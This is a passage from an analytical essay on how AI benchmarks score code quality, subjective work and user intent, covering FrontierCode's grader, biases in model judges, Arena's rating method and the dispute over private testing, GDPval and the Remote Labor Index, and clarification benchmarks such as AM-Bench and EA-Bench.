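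METR found much less evidence of false fails than OpenAI did. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, across 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. But OpenAI's engineers judged whether a task's tests *could* reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether they would merge a particular failed patch, which could have real problems even if the test it failed was unfair. METR also did not cover Pylint, SymPy or Django, the sources of OpenAI's main examples. Neither organisation's figure is a good estimate of the false-fail rate for the whole benchmark.

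### Scoring whether a maintainer would merge

Cognition, the maker of Devin, built a benchmark called FrontierCode to score directly whether a patch is fit to merge. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, from June. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and the criteria for marking them, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from October, keeps most of the method but uses 55% more projects, larger changes, and 43% more criteria that a patch must meet to get any marks.

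The grader combines several kinds of check:

| Quality | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | It runs hidden tests. On open-ended tasks, a language model can first adapt them to the names and wording in the patch. |
| Existing code still works and the project's style checks pass | It runs the project's own commands, which must finish without an error. |
| The model's own tests are useful | It runs them on the old code, where they must fail. |
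| The patch changes only what it needs to | It limits which files and how many lines may change, sometimes with help from a model judge. |
| The code is readable and fits the project | A model judge marks it against written criteria. |

Adapting the tests directly addresses false fails like the one in the Pylint task, since the model no longer has to guess the name of a function. The other checks mostly target false passes. Version 2.0 also has more checks for thoroughness. For example, if a prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part nearby, a thorough patch would fix both.

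Each criterion is either a blocker, which a maintainer would require before merging, or a lesser criterion, such as readability. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) reports that Anthropic's own comparison in November gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 49.1%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. The share of Fable's patches that were fit to merge, meaning they cleared every blocker, must be at least 49.1% and is probably higher, because such patches can still lose marks for lesser faults. If they earned 85% of the available marks on average, the share would be about 58%.

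The models also ran at different effort settings, which control how much work a model puts into a task. Fable ran at Xhigh and Carbon at Medium, so the eight-point gap between them may be partly due to effort. More effort doesn't always raise scores, though. At its maximum setting, Fable cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower than at Xhigh.

This drop could be due to chance, or the model may have done more than the task required. Shahidi and colleagues found on two of their own benchmarks that higher effort improved the overall score but produced larger patches that did worse on a check for unnecessary changes. They note that such a penalty is fair when the extra changes are unwarranted, but not when they are useful. A limit on the number of changed lines doesn't distinguish between these cases.

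### How Cognition tested its grader

Each task's author had to check the grader for false passes and false fails. The author first acted as a lazy or dishonest programmer, trying to get a passing score with a bad solution, and then wrote a valid solution that differed from the standard one to check that it passed. The author also wrote four solutions meant to earn different scores, to make sure the grader could separate them. A Cognition researcher reviewed every task, and researchers solved a random subset.

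Lu and colleagues report that the grader makes 81% fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro, but it isn't clear which errors they counted. They describe the figure as false passes in one place and as all misclassifications in another. SWE-Bench Pro is also a weak baseline, since OpenAI considers about 30% of its tasks broken. The paper does not report how often the grader agrees with maintainers who had no part in writing it, which would be the most useful evidence.

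Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it sells Devin and, according to its research page, trains its own models for software engineering. It sensibly keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, but this also stops outsiders from auditing them the way OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified.

There is no obvious sign that Cognition tilted the benchmark in its own favour. SWE-2, which appears from its name to be a Cognition model, came third of eight on version 1.1 with 50.0% but sixth on version 2.0 with 23.9%. A less visible bias is still possible, because the company's experience with Devin shaped its view of which qualities matter.

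### Has code quality become checkable?

Reviewers used to have to judge whether a new test would catch the bug it was written for. FrontierCode's program does much of this checking by running the test on the old code, which still has the bug. If the test passes there, it cannot detect the bug.

Other parts of code quality still depend on a maintainer's judgement. One FrontierCode task requires a helper called LOG_WARNING that prints warnings to the screen with a standard prefix, and every warning in the project must use it. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text either way, but if somebody later changed the helper to write to a file, only the first line of these warnings would end up there. The task's author made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

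Another maintainer might have merged that patch and left a comment. The task didn't say how to handle long warnings, so the blocker somewhat resembles the unstated requirements that OpenAI treated as faults in SWE-bench Verified. The difference is whether a competent developer could have worked out the requirement. Nobody could infer the name get_annotation from the Pylint issue, but a careful programmer might well realise that "every warning" includes all the lines of a long one. OpenAI uses the same test in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, where it counts a missing requirement as a fault only if a developer could not reasonably infer it. Experts can disagree about what is reasonable to infer, so a benchmark that rewards good inference will always have some borderline verdicts.

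An evaluator could make the LOG_WARNING case less subjective by testing the prediction behind it. A program could change the helper to write to a file, then check whether the whole warning appears there. Similar tests might work for other claims that code will be easy to change later, but someone would have to think of a likely change for each task. These tests wouldn't help with readability, which affects the next person who reads the code.

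METR's results suggest that maintainers agree fairly well on whether a patch is close to acceptable but less well on where to draw the line. Maintainers rejected 32% of human patches that the same projects had once merged, yet they rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being fit to merge. Old issues and changed standards may also explain some of the rejections.

FrontierCode lets each task's author decide what counts as acceptable code. This makes its verdicts repeatable, but each one reflects a single maintainer's standard. Its scores are therefore better evidence of which model writes more acceptable code than of how many patches a typical project would merge. They also measure only the finished patch, not how many corrections a user would have had to make along the way.

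FrontierCode is a better proxy for code quality than tests alone, and parts of what it measures are now checkable in the strict sense. METR's method would show how much better it is. Maintainers who had not worked on the benchmark could review a mix of patches that had and had not cleared its blockers, without knowing which were which. If they merged the passing AI patches about as often as good human ones and rejected most of the failing ones, the grader could replace a maintainer on this kind of work. If they still rejected half of the passing ones, FrontierCode would have the same problem as the tests it was meant to improve on.

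## Scoring work that has no answer key

FrontierCode can use tests for much of its scoring because its tasks produce code. Evaluators can't run work such as a legal memo or a logo to check it, but they can mark it against a rubric, ask a model judge, have people choose between two outputs, or look at what the work leads to. Many benchmarks combine these methods.

### Rubrics

A person or a model judge decides which of a rubric's weighted criteria an output meets:

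rubric score = weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight

Suppose the task is a short speech for a colleague's retirement party, and two models each write one:

| Criterion | Weight | Speech A | Speech B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her years of service | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Names of two colleagues | 2 | Yes | No |
| A joke | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Length under three minutes | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| A toast at the end | 1 | Yes | No |
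| Score | 10 | 100% | 70% |

Speech A could be a flat list of facts with a joke from a greeting card, and speech B could tell one funny story about her first week that everyone in the room remembers. Most guests would prefer B.

The rubric's author could add "moving to the people who know her" with a weight of 10, which would put B ahead by 85% to 50%. But the scorers might disagree about what is moving. Narrow criteria are easier to mark consistently, though they leave out more of what makes a response good.

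A weighted score also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A speech that gets her name wrong would fail, however good the joke. FrontierCode handles this problem with blockers, which reduce the whole score to zero.

A rubric also assumes that its author can think of everything that matters before seeing the work, and this assumption is harder to get around. For *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark of freelance projects, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but found that work could satisfy the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They switched to having people judge each piece of work as a whole.

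### Model judges

A model judge gets a prompt with the original task, one or two outputs, and instructions on what to look for. It usually writes reasoning followed by a score or a choice, which a program extracts. The method assumes that the judge's judgments mostly match those of competent people, and that its mistakes don't favour some models over others.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests the first assumption on OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, where experts compare a model's work with a human's. Experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and a grader built on GPT-5 agreed with them 65.7% of the time. If one called a tie and the other picked a winner, that counted as half an agreement. Two people who picked winners by flipping coins would agree half the time, so the grader got only about three-quarters of the way from chance to expert agreement.

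Model judges can do much worse on other subjects. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's labels an estimated 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the 95% interval for Fable runs from about 50% to 70%, so its result is hard to distinguish from guessing.

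The second assumption fails if a judge has a consistent bias. Researchers often measure biases with pairs of outputs that ought to tie. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses the formula

bias = share of verdicts for the suspect option − share against it

To test for position bias, the researcher shows the judge pairs of identical texts. If the judge picks the first copy in 30 of 50 pairs and the second in 10, and calls the other 10 ties, the bias is 0.6 − 0.2, or 0.4. To test for length bias, the researcher pairs each text with an expanded version of it.

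Position bias can look like length bias. In the length test, the longer text comes first in 34 of the 50 pairs, so a judge that always picked the first text would appear to have a length bias of 0.36 (0.68 − 0.32) unless the researcher also ran the pairs in reverse order. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that length had a stronger influence than position on judges that read both text and images.

A judge's bias towards its own style is hard to detect. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a judge may prefer its own text because that text is better. Checkable tasks can help, because an answer key shows which output deserved to win. Researchers can also keep the text the same and change only the label naming its author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that verdicts shifted depending on whether the label attributed an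 answer to the judge or to another model.

OpenAI's grader may have had this bias too. Its agreement with experts was closest to the human level on work by other companies' models, and lower on work by OpenAI's more capable models.

### Correcting a biased judge

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running every comparison twice, with the order of the two outputs swapped the second time. If the judge then prefers a different output, the evaluator records a tie or asks a person to decide. This stops position bias from helping either model, but it doesn't show which output the judge should have preferred. For example, a judge that always picked the first output would produce only ties.

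The same protocol suggests cutting the longer output to no more than 20% above the length of the shorter one, but this may remove the part that made the longer output better. A statistical correction avoids this by estimating which output the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. On one benchmark with a model judge, the correction raised the correlation with human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. Human voters also like long answers, so the judge had probably favored length even more than they do.

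These fixes don't correct a judge's bias towards its own style. An evaluator could choose a judge from a company whose models are not in the comparison, but this is difficult on a leaderboard that includes every major developer. It may not be enough either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, and that they favour their own model family even when marking against a rubric.

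Benchmarks with human labels need similar checks. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) audited their own pilot of 250 pairs labelled by three human experts. The experts' preferred item came first in 95.6% of the pairs, so a judge that always picked the first item would have achieved that score. A judge that used only clues in the filenames would have scored 91.2%. Evaluators can fix both problems by shuffling the order within each pair and renaming the files.

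### Turning votes into ratings

People often find it easier to say which of two outputs is better than to give either one a mark. The best-known benchmark of this kind is Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, which started in 2023. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them or a tie. The site then converts the votes into ratings, using a formula that also underlies the Elo system in chess:

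chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

If model A is rated 100 points higher than model B, A should win 64% of the time. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, or a win rate of about 91%. Only the gaps between ratings matter, so the overall level is arbitrary.

Elo adjusts the ratings after every vote. Arena now fits a Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same formula but finds the ratings that make all the votes together most probable. This gives a model more credit for beating strong opponents than weak ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists the main assumptions behind Bradley-Terry. The votes must be a fair sample, a chain of comparisons must link every pair of models, and preferences must be consistent, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A would beat C.

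A single rating can hide disagreement between voters. Suppose half the voters prefer model A to model B 80% of the time, and the other half prefer B 80% of the time. Each model wins half the votes, so their ratings tie, even though A would lead by 241 points among the first group and trail by 241 among the second. Two models with indistinguishable answers would also tie, although nobody would prefer either one.

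The ratings also depend on who votes. If the first group made up 60% of the voters, A would win 56% of the votes and lead by 42 rating points, even though the models and everyone's tastes had stayed the same.

Separate ratings for each group of voters would solve this if the evaluator knew how to group them. Arena has had separate leaderboards for fields such as law, medicine and writing since November 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. These divide votes by the prompt's subject, so they don't help when two people make the same request but want different things.

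### Separating style from substance

In August 2024, Arena's researchers tried to find out how much of a model's rating came from the look of its answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the Bradley-Terry model: length, headers, bold text and lists. They measured length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

length difference = (A's tokens − B's tokens) ÷ (A's tokens + B's tokens)

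By this measure, answers of 500 and 520 tokens are almost the same length, but answers of 20 and 40 are very different.

The adjusted model estimates how many rating points a length difference is worth. Suppose a difference of 1 is worth 100 points, and A's answers are always three times as long as B's. The length difference is (3 − 1) ÷ (3 + 1), or 0.5, so A gets a 50-point bonus. If A wins 57% of the votes, its ordinary rating is 50 points higher than B's, but their adjusted ratings are equal. The calculation can separate a model's strength from the effect of answer length because real answers vary in length from one prompt to the next.

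Length mattered much more than formatting. After the adjustment for both, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Arena researchers Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also corrects for loading time.

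Li and colleagues warn that the adjustment may remove some real quality. A worked explanation, for example, can make an answer both longer and better. Whether style should count is also debatable. People who have to read the answers may care about a clear layout, and the unadjusted rating could be more useful to them.

Voters can have position bias, just like model judges. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons, and found that these voters favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model they had just talked to. Arena now corrects for both biases.

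### The dispute over private testing

Singh and colleagues argued that Arena's rules favoured large developers, which could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. They counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

Choosing the best of several scores helps a developer even if all the versions are equally good, because ratings are noisy. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model under different names, and these scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer that can discard the lower score still benefits from the noise.

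The two sides disagree about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues report two simulation results, a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and a gain of about 50 from testing 20. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

Noise alone probably can't produce the larger figures. Each of the two identical copies had a margin of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. With that much noise, the best of 10 identical copies would score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions would require some versions to be much more popular than others.

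LMArena argues that helping a developer find the best version of its model is good. This is reasonable if the most popular version on Arena is also the best for other users. But if that version wins by writing longer or friendlier answers, the developer has mostly learned what Arena's voters like.

There is some evidence that developers can train towards this target. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style prompts. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, but performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a model judge instead of human votes, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on the real leaderboard.

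Since September 2025, Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after its release. In July 2026, Arena also introduced rankings produced by models trained on millions of its users' votes, according to its *Product Changelog*. These rankings make testing cheaper, but they probably reflect the voters' tastes, including any bias that Arena hasn't corrected.

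### Judging work by its consequences

An evaluator can sometimes measure what the work achieves instead of judging it directly. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) does this for one part of research taste, the ability to design good experiments and interpret the results. It measures how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given result.

One benchmark has eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. The coding agent is the same for every model, so differences in coding skill don't affect the score. A run ends after 40 hours of computing time on an H100 chip or 120 hours of real time. If an expert needs 20 hours of computing time to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model has a multiplier of 2.

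Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two on each problem, and compared the model with the best expert attempt, which makes the result more impressive than a win over a typical expert. However, there were only eight problems, and the interval is so wide that the model could be slightly or far more efficient.

The choice of measure also affects how fast models seem to be improving. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, much faster than before. Their final scores show no such acceleration and double every 14.6 months. Both trends can hold because, if scores rise slowly towards the end of a run, a slightly better model may match the expert's final score much earlier.

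This approach assumes that someone can measure the result soon enough and that the result reflects the quality of interest. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure a different part of research taste, the choice of what to work on. Models read the literature up to 2025 and write proposals, which the benchmark compares with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human researchers. But a proposal for an excellent project that nobody pursued would score badly, so the benchmark partly measures how well a model predicts academic fashion.

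### Two benchmarks of professional work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare a model's work with a human professional's:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals' own work in 44 occupations | Freelancers' past projects in 23 categories |
| Size | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | 240 projects, 10 of them public |
| Human working time | About 7 hours on average | 28.9 hours on average (median 11.5) |
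| Raters | Experts in the same occupation | Trained evaluators and subject experts |
| Question for raters | Which piece of work is better? | Would a reasonable client accept the AI's work, and is it at least as good as the human's? |
| Agreement between raters | 70.8% | 94.4% |
| Best result in October 2025 | 47.6% wins or ties (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% of projects (Manus) |

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output and chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, and each task went through about five human reviews.

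Mazeika and colleagues started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. They left out work that needed physical labour or contact with a client, or that raters couldn't easily inspect in a web browser. They then bought past projects from freelancers, including the original brief, the input files and the finished work.

The gap between 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index comes partly from the tasks. GDPval includes many documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the Remote Labor Index also includes animation, architecture and video games. About 18% of the AI deliverables on the Remote Labor Index had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, so many failed for reasons that didn't depend on taste.

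GDPval's raters weren't told which work came from a model, but some could probably guess. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. A rater who disliked AI writing could have marked it down, though the study doesn't show whether this happened.

The Remote Labor Index's 94.4% agreement rate is weak evidence that raters can agree on which work is acceptable. Three people rate each deliverable and the majority decides. In 2025 almost every deliverable failed, and two raters who each passed a random 2.5% of the work without looking at it would still agree 95% of the time.

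Raters also compared AI agents with each other, choosing one of three verdicts each time. They agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, and picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time. These comparisons can separate agents that fail nearly every project. Manus was rated 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, on a scale where the human professionals are rated 1,000. Manus should win about 64% of their comparisons under the rating formula.

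Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen sharply. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Raters who each passed 41% of work at random would agree only about half the time. Mazeika and colleagues also expected agreement between actual raters to fall as AI work became more complex, so the 2025 agreement figure is a poor guide to the reliability of the new scores. But the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is far too large for disagreement between raters to explain.

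### How disagreement limits a scorer

When OpenAI showed a sample of GPT-5's losses on GDPval to a second group of experts, they preferred GPT-5's work to the human's in 23% of their ratings. No scorer could agree with both groups in those cases.

Suppose 80% of experts would prefer output A to output B. A scorer can agree with a randomly chosen expert at most 80% of the time, by picking A. Two randomly chosen experts agree 68% of the time, since both pick A 64% of the time and both pick B 4% of the time. So a scorer that picks the output most experts prefer can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other.

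In GDPval, experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Ignoring ties, this means the best possible grader would agree with an expert between 71% and 82% of the time. The limit is 82% if experts split 82 to 18 on every comparison, and 71% if they are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest. OpenAI's grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, which is 5 to 16 points below the limit.

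A panel can be much more reliable than its members. *TasteBench* (2026) reports that untrained food tasters hardly agreed with each other. When asked which of two products was better, the median taster matched the average of the others only 65% of the time. But the averages of two halves of the panel matched each other 82.5% of the time, which is roughly the ceiling for a model that predicts the panel's ranking. The best model reached 68.3%, about as good as a panel of two.

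Averaging ratings works well when expert raters share a standard but apply it imperfectly, because their mistakes tend to cancel out. If they have different standards, a larger panel only gives a more precise measure of which standard is more common. An 80% to 20% split could come from raters who share a standard but make mistakes, or from two groups with opposite standards. An evaluator can tell these apart by showing each rater the same pair again some weeks later. Raters who make mistakes would often change their choices, while raters with different standards would mostly repeat them.

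Evaluators can also raise agreement by choosing clearer cases. Baig and colleagues had researchers discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, then kept only the labels in which they were strongly confident. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also removes many of the close calls where good judgement might matter most. In the pilot by Wu and colleagues, human experts agreed completely on pairs from several areas of craft, such as book design. All five models tested then scored 100% on the craft pairs, even after the researchers shuffled the positions, so evaluators could not use those pairs to tell which model had better taste.

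## Understanding what the user means

Intent is the result a user wants, including what the request leaves unsaid. Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent, "clean up this branch and push the PR". A branch is a separate line of work on a project's code, and a PR, or pull request, is a proposal to merge that work into the main version. The programmer wants the agent to delete her leftover debugging code, combine fourteen small commits (saved changes) into one, upload the result and open the pull request for her colleagues to review. She does not want it to merge the change or delete her half-finished notes. The agent must infer most of this from the state of the project and what programmers usually mean.

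Following explicit instructions is a different skill from understanding what the user means. If the user had written "combine the commits into one and don't touch the settings folder", a short program could check whether the agent complied. But the agent could pass that check and still push a branch full of debugging code.

Guessing a common default is also different from understanding the user. If 80% of programmers who make this request want their commits combined, an agent that always combines them will be right 80% of the time without learning anything about the user. An evaluator can catch this by keeping the request the same and changing the context. If the project's maintainers ask in their contributor guide that every commit be kept, an agent that understands the request will keep them, while one that relies on the default will still combine them.

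When the context doesn't make the user's meaning clear, the agent has to decide whether to ask. Roughly, a question is worth asking if guessing would do more harm, on average, than interrupting the user. If the agent has a 20% chance of being wrong about the commits and a mistake takes half an hour to undo, guessing loses six minutes on average, so a one-minute question is worth asking. It probably isn't worth asking about the wording of a code comment.

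### Hiding part of a full request

Benchmark authors can make intent checkable with a fairly simple method:

1. Write a complete request and a scorer that checks for the result it describes.
2. Delete part of the request, or make it vague.
3. Give the model the incomplete version.
4. Score its work against the complete one.

The complete request for the branch might include "combine the commits into one". The author deletes those words, and the scorer counts the commits at the end. Running the model on both versions shows how much worse it does without those words.

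Several recent benchmarks give an agent incomplete tasks and let it ask the user for the missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes LHAW, which has 285 incomplete versions of long tasks, each with a gap in the goal, constraints, inputs or background knowledge. The agent has a tool for asking the user. AppWorld-UL sets tasks that run across several apps and leaves some of the facts with a simulated user. According to *EA-Bench* (Xu, Wan and Zhao, 2026), AppWorld-UL measures how many of the expected questions an agent asks and how much it bothers the user.

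### Six kinds of gap in AM-Bench

The most systematic test of this kind, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026), adapts 48 tasks from two existing agent benchmarks and includes seven versions of each. One version is complete. In each of the other six, one element (the goal, some context or a constraint) is either vague or missing. Without its goal, the branch request would be only "here is my branch". Without some of the context, it might not specify which branch she means, and without a constraint, it might omit "don't merge it".

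They ran five models (two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, two from DeepSeek, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses, which makes 20 pairings. They ran each version three times with each pairing, for a total of 20,160 runs (48 × 7 × 20 × 3).

A run succeeds only if it is both complete and compliant. It is complete if it produces the right result through the required steps. It is compliant if it obeys every constraint in the full request, including any the model never saw.

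| Version of the request | Completion | Compliance | Success | Runs that asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Vague goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Vague context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Vague constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
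| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Vague or missing goals lowered completion by an average of 57.2 percentage points, and vague or missing context lowered it by 51.3. Vague or missing constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points, but they lowered compliance by 73.0. A user would quickly notice the first two problems because the task is unfinished. A broken constraint is easier to miss, since the agent delivers a finished result and the user may never check how the agent produced it.

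Context gaps also added about 67,000 tokens to an average run, an increase of roughly 60%, possibly because the agents had to find and compare several candidate sources.

Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on complete requests but came fourth and fifth on the incomplete versions. Success also depended on the harness. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 30.6% of incomplete requests in a harness called NanoBot, the best result for any combination of model and harness, while GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 4.9% in the same harness. An ordinary benchmark, in which requests include everything the model needs, would have been a poor guide to which system handles vague requests best.

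### Giving credit for a question

When a model asks a question in AM-Bench, nobody answers. The run usually fails, even if asking was the sensible thing to do. Huang and colleagues therefore estimate what might have happened with an answer. They replace the result of each run that asked with the average success rate of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task:

estimated success = (successes among runs that didn't ask + runs that asked × success rate with the complete request) ÷ all runs

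If a system attempts one task ten times, asks a question and fails in four runs, and succeeds in three of the other six, its observed success rate is 0.30. If the same system succeeds 80% of the time with the complete request, applying that rate to the four runs where it asked a question gives an estimate of (3 + 4 × 0.8) ÷ 10, or 0.62.

In the real data, the estimate raises success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but only from 25.0% to 31.6% when it is vague. The models asked about missing goals more than twice as often as about vague ones. A missing goal is hard to overlook, but a model can start work on a vague one and may continue with its first guess.

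For missing constraints, success rises only from zero to 3.2%. The gain is small because fewer than one run in twenty asked anything, so it doesn't show that answers about constraints would be useless. If every run had asked, the formula would give 76.5%, the same as for complete requests.

That last figure also shows how generous the formula is. It assumes that the user's answer supplies everything missing and that the model then works as if it had known from the start. It doesn't account for rules the model broke before asking, and it can give a question about a trivial detail the same credit as one about the missing constraint. An agent that began every task with a general request for more details could get a high estimate without noticing any particular gap.

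### How often models ask, and when

A better measure would also count questions that a model didn't need to ask. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) uses task sets in which half the requests are incomplete. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that were about incomplete requests, and recall is the share of incomplete requests that the agent asked about. An agent that always asked would have perfect recall but only 50% precision. Neither score measures whether the questions were useful.

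Matsnev also points out that an agent can be unsure which action will work or unsure what the user wants, and that it should ask the user only in the second case. In the proposed method, the model reports a separate number for each kind of uncertainty and asks when its uncertainty about the request passes a threshold. This did better than a single confidence score for most of the models tested.

Gulati and colleagues recorded how often three models asked questions without being prompted. Each model had 100 sessions on incomplete office tasks, with a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. They call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but asking in about half of the sessions isn't obviously too much when every task had something missing. Newer models have replaced all three, so these rates are weak evidence about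 current ones.

How often a model asks questions also depends on the harness, the software around the model. In AM-Bench, one DeepSeek model asked a question in 47.3% of incomplete runs with one harness and 3.0% with another.

The effect of an answer's timing may depend less on the model. In a second experiment, Gulati and colleagues turned off the asking tool, supplied the missing information at fixed points in the work, and measured the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in three attempts. On one set of tool-use tasks with a missing goal, the share was 0.80 when the model had the information from the start and 0.40 when it never received it. The share was 0.78 when the information arrived 10% of the way through the work and 0.50 when it arrived at 30%. By 70%, the information no longer helped.

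Information about missing inputs, such as which file to use, helped less at first but lost its value more slowly. On coding tasks, supplying a missing constraint near the end still raised the result from 0.56 to 0.68. Some of these groups are small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern makes sense. An agent that has already combined the fourteen commits and deleted the originals learns too late that the programmer wanted them separate, but it can still use "don't merge it" until it merges.

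### Needless questions and lucky guesses

An agent can also waste the user's time by asking for something it could have looked up. EA-Bench measures this on 63 work tasks, with 169 versions that hide facts, add irrelevant material, introduce contradictions or combine these. For the easier tasks, Xu and colleagues worked out the smallest number of facts that the agent would need to get from the user:

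excess requests = facts the agent asked for − facts it needed from the user

In one task, a credit was marked "currently effective" in a file. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra asked the user whether the credit had gone through or was still pending. It completed the task, but it asked the user for one fact when the task required none, so its excess was 1. Moonshot's Kimi K3 asked for a delivery address that was already in the task file.

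Failing to ask did more harm. In another task, the number of camping mats to buy depended on whether to count some that a friend had conditionally promised to bring. GPT-5.5 left those out without asking and ordered four mats, which was the wrong number. In failed attempts on the easier tasks, the nine models asked for fewer facts, on average, than the task required.

The benchmark also separates correct answers that a model had grounds for from those it reached without the necessary facts. On the easier tasks with imperfect requests, 22.7% of successful results were reached without those facts. In some cases the model had guessed what the user wanted, and in others it had skipped a relevant file, so the figure doesn't only measure guesses about intent. But it shows why a correct result is weak evidence of understanding, since a model can pass either by asking what the user wants or by using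 a default that happens to match it.

GPT-6 Astra was much better than the other models tested at asking for missing information. At the lowest level of missing information, it asked for an average of 1.0 facts per task, while the others asked for between 0.2 and 0.6. It passed 82.6% of these tasks and had the facts it needed in every pass. GPT-5.5 passed 52.2%, but had the facts it needed in only half of those passes. This level had only 23 tasks, but the gap is large and suggests that the low ask rates of earlier models weren't a permanent limitation. Astra also asked slightly more needless questions than the others when the request was complete.

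### Choices that come up during the work

So far, the user could have stated the missing information at the start. Often the need for a decision appears only later. While tidying the branch, the agent might find that three of the commits fix an unrelated bug and could either stay in this pull request or go into a separate one. The programmer may have forgotten about them, and the agent can't find out which option she prefers by searching.

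*JarvisBench* (Chen and Chen, 2026) contains 20 single-agent tasks and 10 larger projects built around decisions that belong to the user, such as a preference or a permission. The initial request must be good enough for an agent to make real progress, and the decision must become concrete only after the agent has looked at the material or produced a draft. The agent must not be able to find the answer itself. Chen and Chen rejected tasks that merely left an obvious field out of the prompt.

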